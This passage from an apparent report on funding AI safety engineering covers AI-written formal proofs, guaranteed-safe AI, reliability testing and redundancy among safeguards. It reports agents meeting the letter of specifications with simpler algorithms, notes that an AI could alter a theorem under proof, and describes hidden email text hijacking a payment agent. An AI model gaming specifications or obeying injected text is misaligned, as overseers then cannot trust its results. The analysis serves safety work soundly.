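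At a rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a 500-line payment gate would take about seven and a half person-months. The actual effort would probably be lower, since proof effort has tended to grow faster than program size. That work would let the company rule out faults that tests are likely to miss. Suppose the gate pays twice only when two requests arrive at almost the same instant, which happens with one invoice in ten million. A test on 10,000 old invoices has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding the fault, but a fraudster who knows about it can send both requests together on purpose.

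Proofs like these have held up in practice. seL4's website cites a study in which researchers used six years of computer time to test CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, on random programs. They found no case where the 2011 development version produced wrong code, while every other compiler they tested had errors of a kind that CompCert lacked. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles, including a manned helicopter, that used seL4 and other verified components, and the components withstood the attacks.

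The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The team later extended the proof from the C program to the machine code, so it no longer depends on the compiler but still depends on the hardware. A proof also applies only to the verified version of a program. If the company changes the gate to handle partial refunds, it has to repair the proof as well, and this recurring work is one reason so few companies have used formal verification.

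### When AI writes the proof

Proofs are unusually safe to delegate to an AI. In a proof assistant, a program for writing formal proofs, a small component called the kernel checks every step and rejects a faulty proof however convincing it looks. People still have to make sure the AI hasn't altered the theorem or added the conclusion as an assumption, but software can check for most such changes.

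In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program to meet each one, with a proof that it did. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny is designed to automate much of the proving, while Lean usually requires the programmer to supply more of the argument. On an older test that asks only for proofs in Dafny, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

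*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a language model that wrote about 6,000 lines of proof for one stage of a compiler. The researchers guided it and gave it a template, but wrote none of the proof themselves.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tried the method on Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that do several things at once and share memory. Proofs about such programs are among the hardest in software, and one lemma (a smaller result used to prove larger ones) can take an expert days. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the library's core and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. When the kernel rejected an attempt, the agent saw the error and tried again, up to 30 times.

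It proved every lemma in about 16 days of model time, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries and all 318 lemmas in another collection. Earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight of that collection.

Iris has been public for years, so the model may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues point out that the new proofs differ from the old ones except in trivial cases, but a differently written proof can still follow a remembered idea. The agent also proved 72 out of 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, which is better evidence, though versions of them existed in another proof assistant.

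Human experts had also done much of the work in advance by choosing the definitions and breaking the theory into thousands of lemmas, so the agent only had to connect each lemma to what came before. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what happens when an agent has to find the steps itself. It gave agents 2,705 specifications across 43 software projects. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the programs and prove that they met every specification.

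The best agent, running GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87 percent of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent tested. In the comparison runs, the pass rate was 84 percent for specifications that needed no intermediate lemmas and 51 percent for those that needed a chain of four or more. Some agents were still writing when their time ran out, so the time limit explains part of the shortfall.

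Both experiments suggest that AI has become very good at proving well-chosen lemmas but is less good at choosing them. The payment gate needs few lemmas, so proof is probably no longer the part that takes the most work. For a whole operating system, it may still be. The gain also applies to programs an agent writes, as long as somebody has specified what they should do. It helps almost not at all with verifying the agent's own network, because the difficulty there is usually that the property is false or that nobody can state it.

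The specification also becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. In *Vero*, agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simple, slower one that was easier to prove correct. This met the specifications, which had no speed requirement. Ye and colleagues also invited agents to prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. In the earlier example of the gate, the implementation was the weak part, with a 0.2 chance of being right. If AI raises that to 0.95, the specification becomes one of the weakest parts.

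### Guaranteed-safe AI

An engineer would have to account for every email the language model could receive to prove that it never proposes paying an invoice twice, but she only needs a short program to check this week's list of payments for duplicates. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want to extend this kind of output checking from lists and programs to decisions that affect the physical world.

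*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system by three components. A *world model* describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, either as a proof or as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification but can omit the rest.

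For the invoice system, the world model would describe how the bank handles requests, how the ledger changes and what a fraudster can do. The specification might require that the chance of paying an account not on file be below one in a million per year. Where the engineers are unsure, they can make the model pessimistic. For example, if they prove that the system meets the specification even when a fraudster can send any email at any time, the proof also covers the emails that real fraudsters send.

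The proof wouldn't cover a clerk who changes the account on file after a convincing phone call, unless the model includes such calls. Let ε be the chance of a violation if the world model is right, and δ the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall chance of a violation is then at most

ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in 100, the limit is about 1 percent, and a proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it. The limit doesn't cover harms that the specification leaves out, such as paying for goods that never arrive.

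### How ARIA changed its plan

Most of the funding for this idea has come from ARIA's £59 million programme, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, averaging about £17 million a year.

ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train specialised AI to use them, and a third would test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA planned to give a single non-profit £18 million to train the AI.

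In late 2025 ARIA cancelled that award and moved the £18 million to the tools. General-purpose AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA thought it would achieve more by building tools for existing models than by training its own. It then cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, though existing projects continued. Its reason was that the gatekeeper plan was based on the assumption that companies might not release dangerous AI openly, and events had shown this to be wrong.

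Nora Ammann replaced David Dalrymple as director, and he became technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now aim to make society more resilient by verifying important software, hardware and infrastructure. By then ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some for applications. It invited teams to propose the most ambitious security-critical systems they could verify with current AI, or to attack verified systems to look for weaknesses, with a deadline of 1 July.

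By mid-2026 most of the programme's results were groundwork. The project that ARIA featured on its page had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their processes and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but it doesn't yet test whether anyone can give a quantitative guarantee for an AI system in such a setting. ARIA's change of plan is some evidence about tractability, since a well-funded team that strongly believed in the idea moved towards software, where AI-written proofs were already working. But ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the politics of gatekeepers, and doesn't say that the mathematics failed.

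### Where critics and supporters disagree

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody has anything close to complete symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to collect. He writes that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he finds it puzzling that leading supporters of verification in AI safety mostly dismiss them.

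The problem is serious in biology, for example when the specification is that no molecule an AI designs will seriously harm people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that a world model for this kind of guarantee would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A pessimistic model doesn't solve the problem here, because assuming the worst about every unknown chemical reaction would rule out every molecule. It worked for emails because the gate only needs to compare two account numbers.

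One supporter who replied to Dickson accepted most of his specific points and agreed that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of big obstacles. He expected their use to grow because AI would create more powerful attackers and become much better at mathematics. Results on AI-written proofs since then support his prediction about mathematics. But better mathematics doesn't supply missing facts about cells or people, so his reply is much stronger for software than for biology.

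Another commenter said that chip designers prove properties of small units, such as the circuit that divides numbers, and use random tests for the larger design. This seems the most sensible model for AI systems too. Developers can prove that the gate enforces its rule about account numbers, even if they can't prove that the agent will judge a suspicious invoice correctly.

Critics also point out that nobody can write a specification for "harm". ARIA's thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing. This gives engineers a baseline, but they still have to list the harmful outcomes. People can agree on most of that list for a payment system, but not for a general assistant that gives medical, legal and personal advice to millions of people. A proof based on a partial list might give false confidence.

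Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection to the easier work. He broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but says it is no substitute for making AI itself safe, partly because companies that restricted themselves to such uses would lose to those that didn't. This is a good argument against relying on verification alone, but a weaker one against a grant, since a sound gate reduces the damage from an unsafe agent even if nobody fixes the agent.

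Whether hardly anyone works on verification, as supporters often say, depends on what is being verified. The neural network verification competition had eight teams in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven in 2026. Its team descriptions name 34 different people, not all of them full-time. The claim is stronger for gates, test environments and other software used to contain AI agents, because the people who know how to verify such programs mostly work on something else.

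### What more money would buy

Some useful improvements to neural network verification are cheap. The competition's organisers say that running every entry on rented computers has become expensive, and two companies paid for the computing in 2026. A small grant could cover this cost, a fixed set of problems to reuse each year, and a prize for proofs that an independent program can check. A larger grant could pay for training methods that give up less accuracy. This work would probably lead to better guarantees for small networks, such as aircraft controllers and email filters. Ten million dollars is very unlikely to produce a useful proof about a whole language model.

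At $200,000 per person-year, $10 million would fund 50 person-years of work on ordinary software. By the seL4 team's estimate, that is enough for at least five kernels of similar size to seL4 without help from AI. If AI wrote most of the proofs, the same money should cover more software, but people would still have to choose the components, write the specifications and keep the proofs up to date. Good candidates include payment gates, the isolation barriers around test environments and the software that protects model weights. ARIA's 2026 call covers some of this work, so the foundation could ask which good proposals ARIA couldn't fund.

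Companies will probably keep improving proof-writing for AI-produced code and plans without a grant, because they can sell agents that write correct programs. The foundation's money would add more if it went to finding mistakes in specifications. Two engineers could independently write specifications for the same system, and an AI agent could then search for behaviour that one specification allows and the other forbids. For example, if only one engineer required goods to arrive before the company pays, the agent would find an order that was never shipped but would be paid under one specification and blocked under the other.

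## Reliability: measuring and demonstrating low failure rates

An engineer can prove that the payment gate never pays an invoice twice, but nobody can yet prove that the language model will read an invoice correctly, so the company has to rely on testing for the model. Before letting the agent pay bills unsupervised, the company needs to know how often it fails, and rarer failures take more tests to measure.

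### How small errors add up

An agent can be good at every step of a job and still fail at the job most of the time. Suppose settling a disputed bill takes 100 steps, such as finding an email or comparing two amounts, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it settles the bill about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The two agents would differ by only about one mark on an exam with 100 questions. To settle 99 percent of its bills, an agent would have to get no more than about one step in 10,000 wrong.

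This calculation overstates the failure rate if the agent catches its own mistakes. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and then fixes 90 percent of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent right. This only applies to errors the agent can undo, such as a wrong figure in a draft email, and not to money that has already left the bank.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

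Suppose the company will let the agent work alone only if it mishandles fewer than 1 in 10,000 invoices. An agent that fails with probability p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence, which means that an agent with a failure rate of p or worse should have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so n has to be at least about 3/p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 invoices without a failure. If it allows one failure in the test, it needs about 47,000.

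An agent that only just meets the standard will almost certainly fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the rate the company allows, has only a 22 percent chance of processing all 30,000 invoices without a failure. To have a 74 percent chance, an agent's failure rate must be about a tenth of the allowed rate.

The company receives 2,000 invoices a month, so collecting 30,000 results from real work would take 15 months. If the developer replaces the underlying model every three months, each version handles only 6,000 invoices. Even a perfect record on those shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. A developer with 1,000 customers of this size would collect 30,000 results in about half a day, provided customers notice and report errors.

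When a failure would be disastrous, the required failure rate can be too low to demonstrate by testing alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Test flights would need to keep 1,000 aircraft in the air non-stop for more than 340 years to show that this target had been met.

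### Tests that count for less than they seem to

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are independent. A company could get its 30,000 trials by running 300 old invoices 100 times each, but it would learn nothing new from many of the repeats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

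If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of r, and each invoice gets m runs, then N runs are worth roughly

N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. With r at 0.5, the company's 30,000 runs are worth about 600. A perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.5 percent.

The trials also have to resemble the work the agent will do. If one ordinary email in a million contains hidden white text, a random sample of 30,000 has a 97 percent chance of containing none. A fraudster who discovers that the agent obeys such text can put it in every email, so the failure rate under attack could be 100 percent. Ordinary changes, such as a supplier redesigning its invoices or the bank updating its software, also make the trials less representative, but more slowly.

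Testers need far fewer tests than random sampling requires if they know where failures occur. Suppose an agent can fail only on invoices with changed bank details, which are 1 in 1,000 of the total. To keep the overall failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 of these invoices. About 30 tests on them without a failure would show that, compared with about 30,000 tests on randomly chosen invoices. But the smaller number is enough only if the agent doesn't fail on any other kind of invoice. Research on estimating rare failures is largely about finding the kinds of input that cause failures and checking that none have been missed.

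### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents become more reliable as they become more accurate. They used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. The team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

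Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with 20 percent probability. They used twelve measures in four groups, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their idea of reliability is therefore broader than a failure rate and includes robustness, though not to deliberate attacks.

| Group | What the tests measured | Result |
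|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeating a task gives the same result, actions and cost | Results vary in every model, with little progress |
| Robustness | Success when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | High for tool faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches success, and separates successes from failures | The match has improved, but the separation has improved only on τ-bench |
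| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations in recent models |

The main finding is that two years of gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The most common rule violation in the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for companies that want an agent to pay their bills.

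Consistency matters even when two agents are equally accurate. Suppose each handles 60 percent of a company's invoices correctly. If one always fails on the same 40 percent, the company can send those to a clerk, but if the other might fail on any invoice, the clerk has to check them all.

However, part of the lack of progress may come from how the team scores consistency. An agent that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task scores (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A new model that solves a task half the time is better than predecessors that always failed it, but it scores 0 on that task where they scored 1. This could also help explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that large models have more ways to solve a problem.

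The overall score also leaves out safety, because the team worried that an average would hide rare disasters. That is sensible, but it means the headline result omits one of the clearest improvements. And the study is too small to measure low failure rates. Even if an agent had succeeded in all 825 of its GAIA runs, and the runs had been independent, this would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 0.4 percent.

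The team argues that reliability needs separate work because capability alone ensures it only near perfect accuracy, and agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Their results partly support the opposing view that more capable models will be reliable anyway, since newer models are better calibrated and break fewer rules. The team suspects that companies trained for these qualities on purpose, but can't confirm it. The more promising targets for a funder are the two abilities that hardly improved: giving the same result each time and recognising which results are wrong.

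### What METR's time horizons add

METR measures the length of tasks an agent can complete. It times human experts on each task, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Comparing the two gives some idea of how an agent fails.

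Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate λ per minute of task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−λt). The 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln(2)/λ. The 80% horizon is ln(1.25)/λ, about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take humans that long (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). If the model's failure rate per minute of task length were constant, its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, which suggests that the model fails on short tasks far more often than its success on long ones would imply.

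The mix of tasks probably explains some of this. One commenter noted that most of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks were about cybersecurity, and that the model solved only a quarter of them, compared with about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon was also wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. But even at the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

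Newer models have much longer horizons, but the ratio of their 80% horizon to their 50% horizon is harder to estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The model's 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable, so the ratio is at most about 0.25.

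METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also covers work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running 30,000 trials is not feasible if a person has to judge every result.

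None of these figures comes close to the reliability a payment system needs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50 percent success doesn't measure reliable performance, and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. METR says that measuring a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects the 99 percent trend to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 percent, which are similar to each other.

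Even if METR is right about the trend, the tasks that models can complete 99% of the time could still be very short. For Claude Opus 4.5, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes if the failure rate is constant. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, fitted to both of METR's figures for the model, implies a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. If horizons double every four months and the curves keep their shape, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in about two years under the four-minute estimate and nearly four years under the seven-second one. A funder deciding whether reliability will improve enough without dedicated research would want to know which estimate is more accurate.

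METR's tasks may also be too lenient. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, and METR acknowledges, that very few of them penalize mistakes. An agent that can undo a bad edit and try again doesn't need to be as reliable as one that sends money.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of internal research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their success rate was 79 percent at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time is 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks, and 9 minutes inside Google.

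Naam calculates that METR's trend, extended to the newest models, would give a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some of this gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's human testers are new to each task, and Naam says a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave METR's horizon at least three times as long as OpenAI's.

### What high-reliability engineers do instead

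Aircraft makers can't wait 340 years for a test result, so they calculate failure rates from what they know about the parts. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, describes this method. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument that had to survive inside the sun's corona, though he didn't work on those projects.

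The engineers start with exactly what a device must do and the conditions it will face. They build models that predict its performance from the tolerances of its components, including what happens when a component fails. They then heat, shake and irradiate the device and compare many measurements with the predictions. They would learn little from a pass or fail result, but a measurement that differs from the prediction shows them something the model leaves out. A few dozen tests can support a very low failure rate because each one checks the model instead of adding a single trial to a count. The corona instrument worked the first time, though nobody could have tested it where it would operate.

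Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake for people worried about AI risk to reject the safety practices of other professions. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of specifications for how AI should behave. Byrnes doubts this can work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company alone. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist.

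Byrnes argues that a capable AI would find loopholes in a list of prohibitions if it followed only its letter, and that the list could be one line long if the AI reliably followed its spirit.

He thinks AI developers need the engineers' practices, which he calls the bare minimum for getting something to work the first time in a new situation, but he says nobody understands AI well enough to apply them. A car might be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and hardly work at all in cold rain. Someone with a good understanding of tyres might foresee this, but more laps of the track wouldn't reveal it.

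Several commenters thought Byrnes was trying to solve too large a problem. One suggested aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single model response resist certain attacks 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes replied that this was the indoor track again. Another recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who uses control theory to prevent industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods specify the outcomes they don't want and the system states that could lead to them, without having to describe everything the system should do. A third proposed a switch to cut the power to a data centre, because the switch would be far simpler than the AI it would stop.

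These replies are convincing for the invoice agent. Everyone can agree that money shouldn't go to an account that isn't on file, and the states that could lead to such a payment are few enough to list. Byrnes's objection is much stronger for an AI that invents new kinds of business, since nobody could list its dangerous states in advance. The power switch would help only if somebody recognised the danger in time to use it.

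A commenter who had spent years on large cloud systems wrote that beyond about three nines (99.9 percent), each further improvement costs far more than the last and forces engineers to drop features, make changes slowly and watch the system more closely. Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument for extra nines leaves out these drawbacks.

### The complaint from systems safety

One systems-safety engineer, who also campaigns on existential risk, complains that AI safety researchers hardly use methods from that field. In nuclear power and aerospace, developers argue in a safety case that a system is safe, and independent experts challenge the argument. Named people are legally accountable for the decisions, and operators keep checking the system once it is in service. The engineer says AI organisations doubt such methods apply to them and rely on benchmarks and simulated attacks instead. The engineer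 also blames colleagues in systems safety, some of whom either assume their methods apply to AI unchanged or don't take AI risk seriously.

This is one person's experience, and AI safety groups have started to use some of the methods. FAR.AI's plans, for example, include safety cases. But the 2025 expert survey had no separate category for safety engineers, which suggests that few people expected them to take part.

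Byrnes's objection applies to only some of what the engineer recommends. Nobody can calculate a language model's failure rate from its weights the way engineers can calculate one for a sensor. Independent challenge, legal accountability and the study of near misses don't require understanding the model that well, so AI companies could adopt them now.

### Who pays for the measurements

Companies have commercial reasons to measure everyday accuracy, and OpenAI and Google now publish some of their results. Independent measurement depends much more on philanthropy. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge support from Princeton, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, and computing credits from OpenAI and Google. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and accepts computing credits, but no money, from AI companies.

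As of the last logged update to its time horizons page, in May 2026, METR had no time horizons for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. It cited limited capacity. The tasks are also poorly suited to measuring rare failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts only about 230, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Passing all 230 would show only that an agent's failure rate is below about 1.3 percent.

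Timing people on short tasks would be fairly cheap. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, or about $300 an hour. At that rate, having two people attempt each of 1,000 ten-minute tasks would cost about $100,000. An agent that passed them all would have a failure rate below about 0.3 percent on tasks of that kind.

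Checking the tasks would probably cost more than timing them. If one task in 200 has a wrong answer key, a perfect agent will appear to fail 0.5 percent of the time, which is above the rate the test is meant to detect. This is a realistic worry, since nearly half of τ-bench's airline tasks had errors. The foundation could easily afford such a test, and a company that built one couldn't stop its competitors from using it once it was public.

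The evidence that nobody sponsors research on estimating rare failures is weaker. Neither METR nor the Princeton team measures failure rates anywhere near as low as 1 in 10,000, but AI companies may have unpublished methods.

The gap is clearer for incident data, because the companies that hold it have reasons not to share it. A developer that reports its agents' failures gives useful information to competitors and to anyone who wants to sue. Companies also restrict what outside evaluators publish. Naam says that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a November study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Rabanser and colleagues want the AI field to adopt the incident-reporting culture of safety-critical industries. Governments are better placed than a foundation to require reports, but a foundation could fund a common reporting format and an independent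 body to analyse the reports.

Reports of near misses would be especially valuable. In the earlier example, each customer of the invoice agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fraudster taking over its payment system. With 1,000 customers, it would take 30 years without a takeover to show that the rate was below that. Suppose near misses, such as takeover attempts that only the gate stopped, are 100 times as common. If customers reported all of them and the ratio held, the same 1,000 customers could show this in under four months without a near miss.

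## Fault tolerance: redundancy and shared failures

A fraudster who fools the agent gets nothing if the payment gate still works. Engineers use this kind of backup when they can't make any single part reliable enough. The protection depends mostly on whether the parts fail at the same time.

### How engineers contain a failed part

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two systems that run two programs for the same job and compare their results. Swedish State Railways used one to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signal lights turned red if the programs gave different results. The other controls the slats and flaps on the wings of the Airbus A310, with each program on a separate processor. If the outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew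 uses backup procedures to fly on and land.

The second program provides *redundancy*, a spare way of doing the same job. Running it on its own processor provides *isolation*, which keeps a fault in one part from spreading to the other. Turning the signals red is a *safe shutdown*, which works because trains are safe once they stop. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so the A310 needs backup procedures instead.

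Comparing two programs can show that one is wrong, but not which one. A third program allows *voting*, in which the system follows the majority and keeps running. Suppose each program is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With two programs, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the trains stop needlessly in about 2 percent of cases. With three, a majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), roughly three times as often, but the trains hardly ever stop. Voting also requires programs that are already fairly good. If each one is wrong 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

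In the invoice system, the gate can do much the same job as a red signal by holding a doubtful payment until a clerk looks at it. Paying a day late does much less harm than sending $40,000 to a fraudster. An AI system that adjusts a hospital patient's ventilator can't safely wait for review in this way.

### From one in ten billion to one in ten

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use a calculation to show why AI developers might want many safeguards. One safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a 1 percent chance of disaster. If ten weaker safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, they all fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if all ten always fail in the same cases, the chance of disaster is 10 percent, ten times as high as with the one good safeguard.

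Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers usually describe where with a number called the beta factor, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines as the fraction of a part's failures that come from a cause shared with the other parts. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, they all fail together with probability

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that all the safeguards fail independently. For ten safeguards with p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is about 0.000000000035. Together, the ten are therefore no better than one safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time.

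| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 0.01 | 1.08% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.00% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At β = 0.1, the fourth to tenth safeguards barely reduce the risk. A developer with three safeguards would do much better to halve β, which would nearly halve the risk.

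IEC 61508, the international standard for industrial safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating β. It gives values from 0.5 to 5 percent for the units that make decisions, and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand tells engineers to look for similarities between parts, including the same design, software, staff, procedures and location. Many AI safeguards would do badly on such a list. A company might train an agent, a monitor that watches it and a filter on its outputs from the same base model, and put the same people in charge of all three. β for these safeguards could easily be well above 10 percent, though the checklist wasn't written for them and can't be used to estimate it.

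The formula also assumes that a shared cause defeats every safeguard, when many causes defeat only some, and that the failures are simultaneous. In Rausand's example, humidity in a room damages all the gas detectors, but they may fail a long time apart, so an inspector can find the first broken one while the others still work. With copies of a program, a bad input defeats them all at once.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

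Duplicating hardware works well when parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out. It fails only because of mistakes in its design or code, and an exact copy has the same mistakes. Engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams each write their own version of a program, a method called N-version programming. In their calculations, they assumed that the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

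Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing it with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked heavily.

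Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

By the published counts, a vote among three randomly chosen programs would also have failed on about 37 tests in a million, counting the vote as failed whenever at least two programs were wrong. The average program failed on about 700, so voting would have reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been about 640. Even 19 overstates the typical benefit, because one bad program raised the average a lot. The median program failed only 97 times, less than three times as often as the vote. With so small a gain, a manager who had the money for three programs might reasonably have spent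 it all on testing one.

About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its results. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared ones. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

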